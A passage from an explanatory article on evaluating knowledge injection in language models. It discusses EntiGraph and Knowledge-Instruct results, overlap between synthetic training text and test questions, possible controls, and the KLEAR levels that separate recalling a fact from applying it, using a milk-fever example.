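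Failing a paraphrased question is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the fact. Comparing training texts also may not separate better storage from better access, unless every model gets the same practice before the test. Practice didn't remove every difference, since training on three paraphrases still led to a score of 75.3 percent, compared with 57.9 percent for one version, with the formatting changes and the modified training method.

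### Who combined the facts?

EntiGraph may instead help by adding links that the source passages don't state. Suppose one passage connects milk fever with calcium and another connects calcium with a drug. A model trained on both may learn each link without learning that the drug treats milk fever. EntiGraph prompts the writing model to discuss milk fever and the drug together, so the generated text may state the missing link. This complicates the use of combination questions, because the training text may already contain the answer.

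Yang and colleagues describe this with a mathematical model in which the trained model memorizes every link in its training text and infers nothing. After *t* rounds of generated text, the share of all possible links it knows is approximately

$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\left(1 - \sum_{k}\mu(k)(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

*p* is the share of links in the original documents, and *C* is the share that someone could work out by following chains of those links. Some of these links appear in generated text sooner than others, so the formula sorts them into groups. Group *k* contains a fraction μ(*k*) of the links, each with a chance *a*ₖ of appearing in any one round.

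In an example with 100 entities, the documents contain 3 percent of the possible links. A model that memorizes the documents learns only those links, but with enough generated text it learns about 90 percent, because chains of links connect most pairs of entities. The formula fits the measured accuracy well up to 455 million tokens. This only modestly supports the theory, because a sum like this can fit many curves that rise quickly and then level off.

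If the theory is right, an examiner can mistake recall for reasoning. A question about the drug for milk fever seems to require combining facts when the examiner compares it with the handbook. But a model trained on EntiGraph text may be recalling a sentence in which GPT-4 Turbo had already combined them. A clinic that only wants correct answers doesn't need to care, but the score can't show that the trained model combines facts itself.

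Questions that span two documents are a better test of knowledge, because EntiGraph processes one document at a time. Yang and colleagues show their model comparing a journalist's commentary on American dentistry with the same journalist's commentary on the film *Fight Club*, but a single example is weak evidence.

Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Instruct*, provide more. Their method extracts facts from each document, paraphrases them and turns them into replies to requests such as "Tell me a fact about" a given company. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the results and tested it on two kinds of question:

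| Questions | Before training | After training | With the right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| **About 23 invented companies** | 0% | 81.8% | Over 95% |
| **Combining facts from several news articles** | 22.4% | 56.5% | 80.0% |

Training provided roughly 85 percent of the possible gain on the company questions, but only 59 percent on questions that combine articles. The comparison is rough because the two sets differ in subject and difficulty, but it suggests that a model can learn separate facts well and still have trouble combining them from memory.

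### When one model writes both the lessons and the test

The greatest threat to these results is that a language model often writes the extra training text, and the same model or a close relative may write the test from the same documents. A model given the handbook's page on milk fever twice will probably pick out the same details both times. The training text might then include "Which mineral deficiency causes milk fever? Calcium", and the test might ask which mineral runs low in a cow with milk fever. The two questions are semantic duplicates, so the model being tested would already have trained on nearly the same question, despite the new wording.

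A model may have learned a fact even if its training text duplicates the test question about it, but a correct answer is then weaker evidence that the model can use the fact flexibly. Such duplicates can also distort a comparison between training methods by favoring the method that generates the most test-like text.

The company test in *Knowledge-Instruct* is the clearest case. GPT-4o wrote the company documents, and GPT-4o mini, a smaller model in the same family, wrote the training text. Ovadia and colleagues also generated the 690 questions, presumably with GPT-4o, which graded the answers. To check the training text's coverage, they had GPT-4o answer the questions, and it answered 95.5 percent from the extracted facts alone and 98.4 percent from the full documents. The training text therefore contained nearly all the answers, but the check didn't measure how many test questions it also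 contained in reworded form. The generic requests in the training text reduce the risk of such overlap somewhat, since they don't resemble specific test questions.

The EntiGraph and Active Reading experiments used existing benchmarks, so the model that wrote the training text did not write the test. The model could still have produced similar questions by chance, or because it had seen the benchmark in its own training. *Continually Self-Improving AI* (Yang, 2026), a thesis that extends the EntiGraph work, reports that the generated text shared only 0.24 percent of its eight-token sequences with the source articles. That comparison does not show whether the text resembles the test questions.

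Yang also replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is about as capable as the model being trained. Accuracy started lower but improved at a similar rate and eventually passed the 51.3 percent GPT-4 scored without the articles. The gains therefore can't come only from a stronger model passing on what it already knew. The control doesn't rule out duplicates of test questions, because a weaker model reading the same article could also happen to write one.

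Lin and colleagues did not search for reworded test questions either, but one of their results makes it less likely that such questions explain the gains. They checked whether each method's training text contained the answers to 100 SimpleQA questions. The generated questions and answers contained the most, yet training on them gave a score of 47.9 percent, far below Active Reading's. If near-copies of test questions were the main cause of high scores, training on generated questions and answers should have given the highest score.

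The version of Active Reading aimed at the test deserves more suspicion, because it starts by prompting the model to prepare for a trivia competition and list questions covering everything in the document. But the general version, which skips this step, scored only 3 points lower on SimpleQA and scored higher on FinanceBench.

### Controls for shared questions

Using different models to write the training text and the test is a sensible start. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026) does this for 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports published after the studied model's training cutoff. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini wrote the training text, and GPT-5.4 wrote the test. All three come from OpenAI, so they may share some habits. Even unrelated models will often write the same questions, since almost anyone who reads that copper killed 14 ewes on a farm will ask how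 many died.

A researcher should therefore also search the generated training text for questions that mean the same thing as test items, then train a second model without those questions but with ordinary statements of the facts left in, and compare the two models' scores. Comparing one model's scores on test items with and without such duplicates isn't enough, because the duplicated items probably concern the most prominent facts, which are easier to learn anyway.

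Another control is to keep a whole type of question out of training. If the training text contains only statements that run from disease to cause, reversal questions, which run from cause to disease, will be new to the model. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* separates items about facts stated in a document from items that require an inference. In a similar test, Yang and colleagues gave their instruction-trained models only an article's title and author and asked for a summary. When asked for more detail, the model trained on EntiGraph text added more of the article's main claims and few false ones, while the model trained on the raw articles added mostly false claims.

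The cleanest design would split the handbook's facts in half at random. The writing model could produce practice questions for one half and only prose for the other, with equal amounts of text for each. If the trained model scored 85 percent on the first half and 65 percent on the second, the practice questions would account for the difference of 20 percentage points.

Training on the original documents avoids most of the problem. In ContinuousBench's main news experiment, the models learned from published articles rather than text supplied by question writers.

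### Missing knowledge or failure to use it?

A model that fails an application question may lack the fact, or it may know the fact and not see that it applies. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, separate the two by writing questions that require the same knowledge but differ in how the model must apply it. They define four levels, illustrated here with milk fever:

| Level | What the model must do | Example |
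|---|---|---|
| **A0** | Recall the fact, which is itself the answer | Which mineral is low in milk fever? |
| **A1** | Use a fact that the question explicitly connects to the case | A cow has milk fever. What should a blood test show? |
| **A2** | Judge whether the case fits the fact | A cow collapses two days after calving and cannot stand. Which mineral is most likely low? |
| **A3** | Decide which of several competing rules applies | A cow that calved recently is on lush spring grass, twitching and having convulsions. Is the main problem more likely to be calcium or magnesium? |

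Kim and colleagues used a language model to sort 7,340 questions from three Korean benchmarks, and it placed 61.1 percent at A0, the recall level. A high score on such tests can therefore come mostly from recall. Accuracy fell at the higher levels, but those questions also required different knowledge, so the drop can't be traced to a particular missing ability.

To hold knowledge constant, the researchers started from existing A1 and A2 questions and listed the facts and rules each one needed. GPT-5.5 then wrote harder questions using only that list. Outside knowledge was required by 1.9 percent of the drafts written with the list, compared with 20.4 percent of those written without it. Of 1,964 drafts, 287 passed automated checks and human review.

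Kim and colleagues had both A2 and A3 versions of 30 of the original questions, and none of the eight models they tested did better at A3. The Korean model A.X K1 fell from 51.7 percent at A2 to 21.7 percent at A3, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 93.3 to 81.7 percent, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3 percent at both levels. The absolute scores mean little, because the researchers chose original questions that at least two of three Korean models had failed, and automated screening kept only new questions that a weaker model got wrong.

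GPT-5.4 also read the three Korean models' reasoning and classified their mistakes. From A1 to A3, failures of application rose from 37.3 to 76.9 percent of the errors, and failures of knowledge fell from 41.8 to 14.3 percent. Knowledge failures also fell as a share of all answers, from about 31 percent (28 of 90) at A1 to 10 percent (13 of 129) at A3. If the questions at both levels need the same knowledge, making that knowledge harder to apply shouldn't reduce knowledge failures. The longer case descriptions may have reminded the models of the right rule, or GPT-5.4 may have classified mistakes differently at A3. Choosing A1 questions that the models had already failed could also have inflated the A1 rate.

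Giving the models the knowledge is a more direct test. Kim and colleagues added three relevant facts to each prompt, written without reference to the particular question. At A2, seven of the eight models then scored between 83.3 and 100 percent. At A3, accuracy ranged from 62.7 to 94.3 percent, so the models still made many errors with the facts in the prompt. Adding statements about how the facts relate, such as which rule is the exception, raised A3 scores by another 2.9 to 15.3 points.

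The veterinary company can use the same method on facts from its handbook. Suppose its trained model answers 80 percent of the A0 questions but only 45 percent of the A2 questions about the same facts. The company repeats the A2 questions with the relevant handbook sentence in the prompt. If the score rises only to 50 percent, the model mostly fails to use facts even when they are in the prompt, and training it on more restatements will probably help little. If the score rises to 85 percent, the model can use the facts but doesn't recall them from a description of the case. The company could then try training text that describes a collapsed cow before naming milk fever.
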